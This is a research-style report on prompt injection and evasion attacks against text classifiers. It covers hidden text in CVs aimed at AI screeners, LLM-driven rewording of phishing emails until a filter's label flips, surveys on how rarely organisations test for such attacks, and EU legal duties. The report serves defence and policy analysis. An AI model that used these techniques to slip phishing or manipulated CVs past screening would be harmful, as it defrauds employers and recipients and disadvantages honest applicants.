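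In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of them. They used two detectors. One looks for type that is tiny or close to the background colour, then uses a language model to judge whether the text was hidden by accident. The other compares an image of the page with the text extracted from the file. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions. They were mostly lists of skills or invented experience, which could sway a keyword search as well as a language model. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know employers use automated screening but can't see or query the specific system.

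Greenhouse, a hiring platform, also estimated 1% for the first half of 2025. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, found hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI, though its head of data science told The Independent that the share of all CVs was probably in single digits. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a summary of the hireEZ study, reports that the number of CVs with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The study itself found that their share of all CVs fell slightly in the most recent year, so at least part of the rise comes from people submitting more CVs.

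It is much less clear whether the trick gets anyone a job. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with an ordinary CV, and six from about 30 with hidden lines that ChatGPT had helped write. She had no comparison group, and people for whom the trick failed are less likely to talk to a reporter. The hireEZ study did not test the effect on hiring, for ethical reasons. A ManpowerGroup executive quoted by Fortune (2024) thought the trick worked but might account for only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted CV and a rejected one. Some recruiters also reject anyone they catch using it.

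### What practitioners have noticed

Individual cases can't show how often classifiers are attacked. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, and 24 of them (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems or workflows. Only five of the 24 descriptions concerned an attack on a model, of which two involved training data and three involved evasion. Of the rest, six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks such as stealing computing power, and nine were blank or too vague to classify.

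Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. The third was a comment about job-seekers who "spam to optimize their strategy", which probably involved text. The survey therefore contains one likely evasion attack on a text classifier. Under a different question, a respondent also mentioned the users who probed the comment filters. The sample covered all kinds of AI, and up to 35 of the 139 respondents were academics with no industry experience, which could make attacks look rarer than they are. More importantly, respondents could report only attacks they had noticed.

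Many of them didn't consider evasion relevant to their systems. The most common reason, which 11 people gave, was that an attacker couldn't get at the input data. Seven doubted that anyone would want to.

### How many systems can an outsider query?

In a follow-up survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked how often the first of those reasons holds. They asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do with one of their AI systems. In 34.6% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, as black-box evasion requires. In only 4.1%, they could also access the model itself, as white-box evasion requires. In a further 7.4%, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the outputs. An email filter usually belongs in that last group, because anyone can send it a message but few senders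 learn what happened to their message.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
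| No limit | 15.5% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Eight of the 11 papers described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any respondents reported a query limit in that range. Most systems that accept queries allow either very few or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice.

The published attacks are still relevant. About 29% of the systems in the survey allow enough queries for an attack that needs 100. At least 24% allow enough for TextFooler, which needs 166 to 357 for a short text. An attack that needs ten tries, like the agents that reworded political claims for fact-checkers, could be run on up to 44%, depending on how many systems in the lowest group allow ten. An attack that needs fewer queries can therefore reach many more systems, and attacks that use language models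 need far fewer than earlier ones.

These figures describe what access attackers have and don't measure how often attacks succeed. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services that classify images and found them less effective than research papers had reported. The survey also covered AI systems of every kind, not just text classifiers, and it ran in the spring and summer of 2023, so the mix of systems has surely changed. Respondents could report only the routes they knew about. A Proofpoint customer in 2019, for example, might well have answered, wrongly, that outsiders couldn't see any scores.

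### Do real attackers search, or just guess?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. White-box attackers compute gradients to work out which changes matter most. The paper's reasoning is that attackers choose whichever effective method takes the fewest resources, and sensible defenders deal with the most likely threats first.

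Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its model was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and a small number of the others that they examined used decades-old tricks. Their evidence also includes a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past black-box detectors. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing.

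Large platforms also make it difficult to search for edits that get past a classifier. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to submit many queries. The verdict combines several layers and isn't instant, so an attacker can't easily tell which edit changed it.

The phishing sample contained only pages that scored close to the model's threshold, so a page that fooled the model completely would not have been in it. But programs like TextFooler stop as soon as the label flips, so the texts they produce often end up just past the threshold, and similar attacks on websites would have had a fair chance of appearing in the sample. Finding none is real evidence, but only about one company's detector in one month. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

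That claim is also limited to attacks that compute gradients, which TextFooler and other attacks that work from scores or labels alone don't do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could make random changes to malicious software and keep the best ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to break into a network undetected. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no new evidence, and it doesn't rule out less demanding kinds of search.

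A more serious objection is that nobody would notice a subtle attack. The documented cases all left something to find, such as invisible characters, white type or a conference talk. If a phisher rewords the parcel email until its score drops from 0.57 to 0.46, the result looks like any other phishing email that the filter missed. The only trace of the search would be a series of near-identical messages, and a company that doesn't monitor for those can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary miss. Crude attacks must therefore be over-represented among the known cases, though nobody can say by how much. The absence of subtle attacks from the record is weak evidence that they aren't happening, though the objection doesn't show that they are.

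The argument from cost has weakened since 2022. Rewriting a message well used to take a person's time, but Sultana and colleagues' attack with GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per message. At that price, rewriting each of the 2.37 million emails on the peak day of the funding campaign would have cost about $166,000, but a bulk sender can rewrite one email and send it to everyone. A new version every five minutes, which is how often Proofpoint said it updated its rules, would cost about $20 a day.

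Attackers can get new wording more easily than feedback on whether it works. The GPT-4o attack needed the filter's label after every attempt, which a phisher outside the company normally doesn't see. If the filter is widely sold, the phisher may be able to open an account that uses it and send test emails there. That wouldn't work against a model that a company trained for itself and runs on its own servers. Such a model is also a less attractive target, because getting past it gives access to only one company's inboxes. None of the documented cases involves a sender who used a language model to search for a way past an email filter. The closest case is the graduate who asked ChatGPT for hidden lines, and she sent her applications without knowing whether any screening system would read them.

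## How often do organisations test, and why so rarely?

Organisations seem to rarely test their own classifiers by attacking them. The evidence comes from interviews and surveys about AI systems of every kind, none of which covers text classifiers separately, so nobody knows exactly how rare this testing is or, for example, what share of companies test their phishing filters.

### Interviews and surveys up to 2023

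Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, from Fortune 500 companies to non-profits and government bodies. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. When they asked whether the organisation secured its machine learning systems against attack, 22 said no and three said yes. The other three, all government bodies, gave no clear answer. (The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, which seems to count the unclear answers as noes.)

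An organisation that does nothing to secure its models is unlikely to attack them in tests, so probably no more than three of the 25 did any testing. The sample should also have made the industry look good, because 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. Yet only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

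Between July and October 2020, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 people who worked with machine learning for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. The survey described four attacks, including evasion, and 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. The paper also reports that 10% to 20% had carried out an attack themselves, for instance to test a defence, but the questionnaire asked whether people had taken measures against each attack, so the figure probably counts defences, not tests. Awareness among practitioners in general may well have been lower, because people knew from the introduction that the survey was about security and privacy, and only 94 of the 1,471 who opened it finished.

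*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct figure. Of the 21 data scientists and engineers interviewed, one had checked a model for weaknesses to attack before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. The researchers hired participants through a freelancing site and didn't mention security in the advert, which should have kept out people with a special interest in it. But most participants built things like sales forecasts, house-price estimates and transcription software, which outsiders seldom have a reason to fool. Testing may therefore be more common among people who build phishing filters, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few people.

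### What the newer surveys measure

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once.

These figures cover any kind of security assessment. A company could truthfully say yes after checking where a vendor stores its data and who can log in, without sending the product a single email altered to fool it. The rise is good evidence that more organisations think about AI security before deployment, but it doesn't show that more of them test their classifiers with adversarial inputs.

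The closest thing to a survey about phishing filters is *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey of 536 security and IT staff by SANS, an organisation that trains security professionals. It asked how they judge AI tools used for security work, including threat detection. The most common measure, at 45%, is the time and money saved. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the tool catches, and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. To check the tools, 52% hold periodic reviews, 49% examine incidents afterwards, 41% run the AI alongside older systems and 29% compare it with industry benchmarks. None of these methods involves attacking the tool.

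SANS Institute (2026) also announced, from the same survey, that red teaming had gone "from minority to majority practice", with 61% of practitioners now using AI for it. Red teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail before real attackers do. These practitioners use AI as a tool to red-team other systems, such as company networks, so the figure doesn't measure how many red-team the AI itself.

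Companies that sell security or testing services have published figures too, and these vary wildly:

- HackerOne, which surveyed more than 300 security leaders, found that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems. But IT Brief New Zealand reports that two-thirds of the same respondents said they formally test at least 61% of their systems.
- Applause found that a third of organisations use rigorous methods such as red-teaming, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*. More than half of its respondents named chatbots and customer support tools as the main thing they were building.
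- Kiteworks found that only 6% of education organisations had red-teamed their AI, as THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports. The survey had 225 respondents in ten industries. If it spread them evenly, the 6% is one or two people.

HackerOne's two results can both be true, since a company can test most of its systems without testing any of them comprehensively. HackerOne also announced a 28-point "AI Security Gap", apparently by subtracting the two-thirds who test most of their systems from the 94% who run more AI systems than a year ago. This difference means very little because the two percentages measure different things.

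The surveys therefore support only a rough conclusion. In the early 2020s, hardly any organisations tested their models by attacking them. Since then, many more have started to review AI security in some form, and an unknown fraction of those reviews includes adversarial testing.

### What people learn, and what they don't

Researchers know more about why people don't test than about how many do, mostly because of work by Mink and colleagues. Nearly half of their participants had never heard of attacks on machine learning models. After hearing a definition, one said he had known about security problems with data but not with models.

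The participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, and almost none of these required them to know about adversarial attacks. Company security training covered passwords and how to spot phishing. Nobody had come across the subject in an online course. Three had met it at university, all in master's programmes, but none could describe a specific defence. Several had heard of it only through podcasts, blogs or social media. Clients and managers often set a project's requirements, but participants thought these people were also unlikely to know about the attacks, so nobody involved was likely to ask for a test.

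Similarly, in Boenisch and colleagues' survey, only 30% of respondents had learned anything about machine learning security or privacy at university, while 73% had learned about it on the job. Respondents with more years of machine learning experience tended to be more aware of these issues, but those with a higher degree did not. The 65% who called securing their models important or very important knew no more about it than the rest.

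Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners who said they knew about attacks on machine learning worried more about each one and worked in organisations with more safeguards. The causation could run either way, since people who already worry about attacks have a reason to read about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks was associated with an education in security but not with one in machine learning. This would fit the idea that data scientists don't test because nobody taught them to think about attackers. But the evidence is very weak, because the study had just 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, and only two had never worked with machine learning.

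Expertise still seems to be scarce in 2026. Half of the respondents to Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* named a lack of in-house expertise as a top barrier to securing AI. Pentera sells security testing, so it has an interest in that answer, but the answer is not surprising.

### Accuracy mistaken for assurance

People who build classifiers do test them, often thoroughly, but for performance on ordinary data rather than robustness to attack. Nearly everyone in Mink and colleagues' study measured this performance automatically, with scores such as F1. A high score does not indicate how accurate a classifier will be under attack.

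Some participants also tried to break their models by hand. One told his colleagues, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". This is closer to an attack, and an observant colleague might well find a real weakness. But the teams were looking for honest mistakes: wrong formats, negative numbers, very long numbers and complicated sentences. A phishing email that someone has reworded until it gets past the classifier contains none of these oddities.

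The SANS figures on recall suggest that many security teams would struggle to notice a successful attack. Evasion produces false negatives, so it lowers recall. A team that tracks only the hours its filter saves would see nothing wrong, because an email the filter misses takes up none of the analysts' time, at least until someone clicks on it. Recall is hard to measure on live email because the company has to know how much phishing its filter missed. Testing avoids this problem because the tester knows the true label of every email.

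### Wrong beliefs about what an attacker needs

Some people who have heard of these attacks wrongly believe that they require a break-in. One of Mink and colleagues' participants worked for a company whose customers could send inputs to its models over the internet. He thought adversarial examples were possible only if someone "managed to get so deep inside" the company's systems that they could change its data, but any customer could have sent an altered input. Another, who worked in banking, relied on the security team as the first line of defence. Keeping intruders out doesn't prevent evasion, because an attacker can send inputs the same way as everyone else, as the sender of a phishing email does.

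These mistakes are easy to make. When the interviewers explained the attacks and gave examples, several participants made them immediately, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, five people dismissed evasion, citing how well they protected or checked their training data, which defends against poisoning, not evasion. Another listed access controls, logging and encryption. These protect stored data, but a phishing filter's input comes from strangers.

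One security analyst interviewed by Kumar and colleagues showed a different misunderstanding. The analyst said the organisation worried mainly about targeted phishing and malicious software, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" by comparison. But if a classifier decides which emails reach employees, evading it is part of phishing. The World Economic Forum found that phishing detection was the most common use of AI in cybersecurity, at 52%. An organisation that considers phishing its biggest threat already has a reason to test its filter, even if nobody there considers this machine learning security.

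### Nobody's job

At the company with the phishing filter, data scientists built the model and check its accuracy, while the security team deals with employees who have fallen for phishing emails. A good test needs the data scientists' knowledge of the model and the security team's knowledge of what phishers do. If nobody tells them to work together, each team may assume that testing the filter against attacks is the other's job.

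Participants repeatedly told Mink and colleagues that responsibility for security was unclear or that they had little contact with the security team. One said of that team, "We have never worked on a project together." Another said that no specific person was responsible for security. When asked whose job it would be to protect the models, participants named the security programmers, the IT department, the web developers and the owner of the company. Some removed private information from data without being asked, so the problem wasn't always a lack of goodwill. Only one participant's company had a team dedicated to attacks on machine learning.

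Boenisch and colleagues found a less extreme situation, in which somebody was usually responsible for the security of the models, whether the respondent, a group or a designated expert. But some companies of every size had nobody responsible, so the gap isn't limited to small firms with too few staff.

By 2026, 76% of security teams in the SANS survey had a role in governing their organisation's AI, up from 68% a year earlier, but more than half of respondents said they had no formal framework for auditing it. Security leaders were also more likely than practitioners to report a formal programme for managing AI risk (50% compared with 36%). Bromiley suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal". Both explanations are plausible, but only 57 leaders took part, and they didn't necessarily work for the same organisations as the practitioners,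 so part of the gap could be a difference between employers.

### Time, money and the fear of losing accuracy

A data scientist who knows about the attacks and has permission to test for them still has to find the time. "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses," one of Mink and colleagues' participants said of his projects. Another pointed out that just learning enough about the subject would take a lot of time.

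A participant who worked for a defence contractor thought that an organisation would need three or four specialists for testing, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. That may be realistic for a permanent team defending military systems, but testing a phishing filter costs far less. Sultana and colleagues paid 7 cents per message for their attack with GPT-4o, so attacking 1,000 phishing emails at that rate would cost about $70. Nearly all of the expense is the time people spend planning the test, checking whether the altered emails still work as phishing, and dealing with the results.

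People also worry that making a model more robust will make it less accurate. Most of the 12 people in Kakkad and colleagues' survey expected security measures to affect accuracy. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, who built financial models, said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it meant lost money. Another thought customers would accept it if the alternative was the collapse of the project. The worry is reasonable, since some defences do reduce accuracy, but testing does not, because a team can attack a copy of the filter without changing the real one. The worry may still discourage testing indirectly, because a team has less reason to look for weaknesses if it expects the fix to reduce accuracy too much.

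### The tools exist, but few people maintain them

None of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of any software for testing or defending models against attack. Several said they would look for a ready-made Python package or a feature in the cloud service they already used. Others had tried to rebuild methods from research papers and found it "never straightforward". Yet such packages had existed for years, including TextAttack, which came out in 2020. Boenisch and colleagues asked about three of the older general packages, CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and very few respondents had used any of them. At that time, the main obstacle was that people hadn't heard of the tools.

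A newer obstacle is that many of the tools are no longer updated. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 28 freely available tools. Five were active, meaning that someone had changed their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Another 22 were inactive, and the owners of the last one, PromptBench, had closed it to further changes. The researchers estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about three years and five months, and that only 30% are still active after five years. Popular tools can become inactive too, including CleverHans, which more than 6,400 GitHub users had starred.

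A data scientist may need a few days to get an inactive tool running, because these tools depend on other software that changes often. The tool may still work, but its attacks are no longer updated. Most of the 28 tools concentrate on deep learning models and evasion attacks, and fewer support language, so there are fewer than 28 to choose from for text.

The lack of a maintained tool matters less than it used to. The classic attacks that older tools automate are much less effective against some newer classifiers, while rewriting attacks mainly need a language model, some instructions and a short program that submits each version to the filter. A competent programmer can build this without a special package, though a maintained tool would still save work and make results easier to compare.

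### Classifiers that someone else built

Many organisations don't build their own classifiers. Of the 28 that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, ten relied on machine learning services from other companies, and 16 built models with free software such as TensorFlow. Security analysts often assumed that the large companies behind such software had already tested it against attacks. One respondent said of the service providers, "we expect them to provide these robust algorithms". The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells such services, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate customers' expectations.

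The assumption is wrong for free software. TensorFlow is a set of tools for building models, and a model built with it can be as easy to fool as any other. The assumption is more reasonable for a finished service, because the provider knows its own model best and may well have tested it, but the customer usually can't see the test results or the model. One of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents said that he relied heavily on cloud services and hoped their default security was enough. By 2026 buyers had become warier, and 42% of security leaders in the SANS survey named the effectiveness of vendors' AI as a top concern.

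An organisation that can't see inside a model can still run black-box tests on it, though not white-box ones. For example, a company that buys its phishing filter can send altered phishing emails to a test account and count how many arrive. If the result is bad, it can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can complain, change the settings, add a second check or buy something else. It would also have to repeat the test from time to time, because the vendor may change the model.

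### When not testing makes sense

An organisation can have good reasons not to test. If a classifier only sorts a company's own old documents, nobody is writing text to fool it. Even where somebody might gain from fooling a classifier, the damage may be small, or a person may already check every important decision. Half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely. Ten people said that evasion didn't apply to what they used the model for. One of them worked with podcast recordings that several distributors stored separately, so an attacker would have had to alter all of the copies.

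There is some evidence that organisations respond sensibly to risk. In the same survey, those that had already seen someone get round an AI system, or that expected an attack, had more safeguards. The size of the organisation made no measurable difference. The safeguards included documentation and incident response plans, so the result doesn't show that these organisations tested more.

Whether a test is worth its price depends on a simple sum:

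value of testing per year = expected yearly loss × share of the loss that testing prevents

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort complaints, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone will exploit it and cause a loss of $400,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If testing and the repairs that follow would halve that loss, they would save $10,000 a year, so a test that costs $40,000 would cost more than it saves. It would break even if the chance of an attack were 20%, or if the loss were $1.6 million.

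The phishing filter is different because people attack it every day. Suppose that senders who reword their messages get an extra 20 phishing emails a day past the filter, or 2% of the 1,000 sent to the company daily. This is about what would happen if a quarter of the senders used edits as effective as those in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's test. If one in 1,000 of the extra 7,300 emails a year leads to a loss averaging $20,000, the company loses $146,000 a year. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented figures.

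| | Complaint sorter | Phishing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that cause a loss, per year | 0.05 | 7.3 |
| Loss from each | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20,000 | $146,000 |
| Saved if testing halves the loss | $10,000 | $73,000 |
| Cost of the test | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Net result | –$30,000 | +$33,000 |

For the phishing filter, the test pays for itself once about 11 extra emails a day get through. Both columns depend heavily on the assumption that testing halves the loss, and there is no good evidence for that figure or any other. The test saves nothing if the company files the results and leaves the filter as it is.

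This argument is a good reply to complaints about time, cost and lost accuracy, because all of these count in deciding whether a test is worthwhile. So do poorly maintained tools, which make a test more expensive. A data scientist is right to skip the test on the complaint sorter if the project has no money for it. The argument also helps somewhat with bought-in classifiers, because the buyer's own test will prevent less harm if the vendor has tested the product well, and the buyer may be unable to fix the problems it finds.

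Someone who has never heard of evasion, or who thinks it requires a break-in, can't estimate the chance of an attack, and a high accuracy score doesn't help. Where testing is nobody's job, nobody is likely to work out whether it's worthwhile. People in these positions can still be right to skip testing, but only by luck. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants, who worked on things like sales forecasts and house prices, probably didn't need the test they skipped. But the same habits would have led them to skip it for a phishing filter.

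Even a company that carefully compares the cost of testing with its expected losses from attacks may misjudge how likely an attack is. It will probably base its estimate on the attacks it has seen, and a company that doesn't monitor for attacks will have seen very few. The comparison also leaves out other people's losses. If a job applicant gets an interview by hiding text in a CV, the employer may hardly notice, but a better candidate may have missed out on that interview. Legal duties can make an organisation take some of these losses into account, or require it to test regardless of the comparison.

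Organisations can usually run a smaller test than the $40,000 one. For the complaint sorter, any test that costs less than $10,000 and halves the expected loss is worth doing. A smaller test would probably prevent less of the loss, but it could also correct the estimate of the risk. If a data scientist spends two days rewording 50 complaints with a language model and none jumps the queue, the company has somewhat more reason to stop there. If 30 do, the 5% estimate was probably too low.

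## Do laws and standards require robustness testing?

Very few laws require an organisation to attack its own text classifier. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, comes closest to imposing a general duty. But its requirement covers only a short list of uses, which doesn't include phishing filters, and it doesn't start until December 2027. Most other documents on the subject are voluntary guidance.

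### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires them to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a CV in an unusual format. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, where it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. Safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), read both requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to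 performance. They also find shortcomings in the wording and hope technical standards will make up for them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks, but sets no test or pass mark. Articles 9 and 13 go a little further. Article 9 requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and sells it or uses it under their own name, to test the system before selling or using it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system.

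The provider of a CV screener has to do some testing and record the results, but it chooses the metrics and thresholds. It could decide that 60% accuracy under attack is enough, or argue that measures against adversarial examples aren't appropriate for its product. For CV screeners and most other high-risk uses that involve text, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside examiner. Authorities can check later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

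### Which text classifiers count as high-risk?

The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive. A classifier can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but ordinary email filters and moderation tools aren't.

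CV screening is on the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks candidates or sorts them into "high fit" and "low fit" is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. A tool that only organises CV information for recruiters to search is exempt.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives more examples that involve language. Systems that classify emergency calls by urgency are high-risk, as are those that assess the severity of cases in a mental health crisis service's chats. A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is also high-risk, even though a person examines every flagged claim, because the flag itself can delay or suspend a payment. A system that only decides which official should assess a claim is not high-risk, and neither is one that handles complaints about loan decisions. The complaint sorter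 from the previous section would probably not be high-risk either.

Nothing on the list covers spam or phishing filters. The closest entry is for safety components of critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, but the Commission's draft excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, including, as one example, a system that detects suspicious email addresses. A company may therefore have a legal duty to protect its CV screener but none under this Act to protect its phishing filter, even though criminals try to get past the filter every day. This makes some sense, because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a job applicant has more at stake in those areas than a company that loses money.

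Content moderation isn't on the list either. Platforms have separate duties, described below.

The hardest cases are classifiers that sort documents in one of the listed areas. The Act exempts "narrow procedural tasks", and the draft guidelines give the example of sorting school or university applications by the level applied for. A classifier that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify, because its labels affect the decision that follows. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that profile people. Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting up a system. If one classifier sorts CVs by occupation and passes them to another that ranks them, the two may count as a single high-risk system. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document their reasons and register the system.

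These boundaries could still move, because the guidelines were published as a draft for consultation. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 and arrived in May. The guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to comply.

### When the duty starts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the listed uses, including CV screening, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

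Systems already in use before the start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that starts using a CV screener in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without anyone having to meet Article 15. How long it stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change, since vendors retrain classifiers often.

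One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers preparing for 2027 therefore have no official account of what level of robustness is appropriate. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for deciding this, but no authority has to use them.

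### Rules for software, platforms and banks

A commercial phishing filter may also come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and mostly applies from December 2027. The act requires manufacturers to test the security of their products regularly, but it doesn't prescribe any test with altered texts. High-risk AI systems that meet its requirements count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements. Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue, so some providers may be able to deal with them mainly through the Cyber Resilience Act.

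The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. That is more than most organisations disclose, but an error rate on everyday posts shows very little about how the tools handle attacks. If deliberately disguised posts are a tiny share of the total, missing every one would barely raise the rate, and the platform may never find out about them.

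The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess how deliberate manipulation of their service contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content, and take measures to reduce those risks. The law lists testing their algorithms as one possible measure. A regulator could reasonably ask a platform whether it has tried to get disguised posts past its classifiers, but the law doesn't specify that test.

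In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance for banks on checking their models, known as SR 11-7. It called for tests of whether a model is accurate, robust and stable over a range of inputs, and for review by people independent of the developers. Its broad definition of a model covers a text classifier that turns messages into scores. But the guidance was written with credit and market models in mind, where extreme inputs come from unusual conditions rather than from an opponent. A bank's reviewers could include adversarial examples, though the guidance does not call for them.

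Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, comes closest to requiring real attacks. It has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms that the authorities select must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems, at least every three years. If the testers start by sending phishing emails, they also test the email filter. But their aim is to get into the firm's systems, so they have no reason to send hundreds more emails once one has worked. The test can therefore show that someone can get past the filter, but it doesn't measure the filter's accuracy under attack.

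### What the guidance contains

None of the following documents is binding by itself, but a customer can require any of them in a contract. The last column shows whether each document contains a test, a metric or a pass mark for text.

| Document | What it is | Test, metric or pass mark for text |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's adversarial machine learning report, 2025 edition | Taxonomy of attacks and defences | Describes attacks; no required test or pass mark |
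| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Ways to assess neural networks | Methods only; the user sets the limits |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | General test practices; no pass mark |
| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI | Require security testing; no metric or pass mark |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Practical test cases | Includes an evasion test; the organisation decides what result to accept |

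The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful before testing starts, because it gives security staff and data scientists shared terms for what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a technical report from the international standards bodies, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that no change within stated limits can alter a model's output. The company's simple word-counting filter is an easy example. An email of ten words with four permitted synonyms for each has 5^10 (almost 9.8 million) possible versions. If we ignore two-word phrases, the filter adds up a weight for each word, so a tester can find the worst version by choosing the word with the lowest weight at each position. If the original sum is 2.0 and the swaps can lower it by at most 1.5,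 every version has a sum of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.62. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 will therefore block all of them.

This proof is stronger than any search result, because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. For a neural network the calculation is much harder, and often can't prove anything useful about long texts or large sets of changes. The proof also covers only the listed synonyms. If a phisher paraphrases the whole email, the new text is not among the 9.8 million versions. The standard lets the user decide which changes to include.

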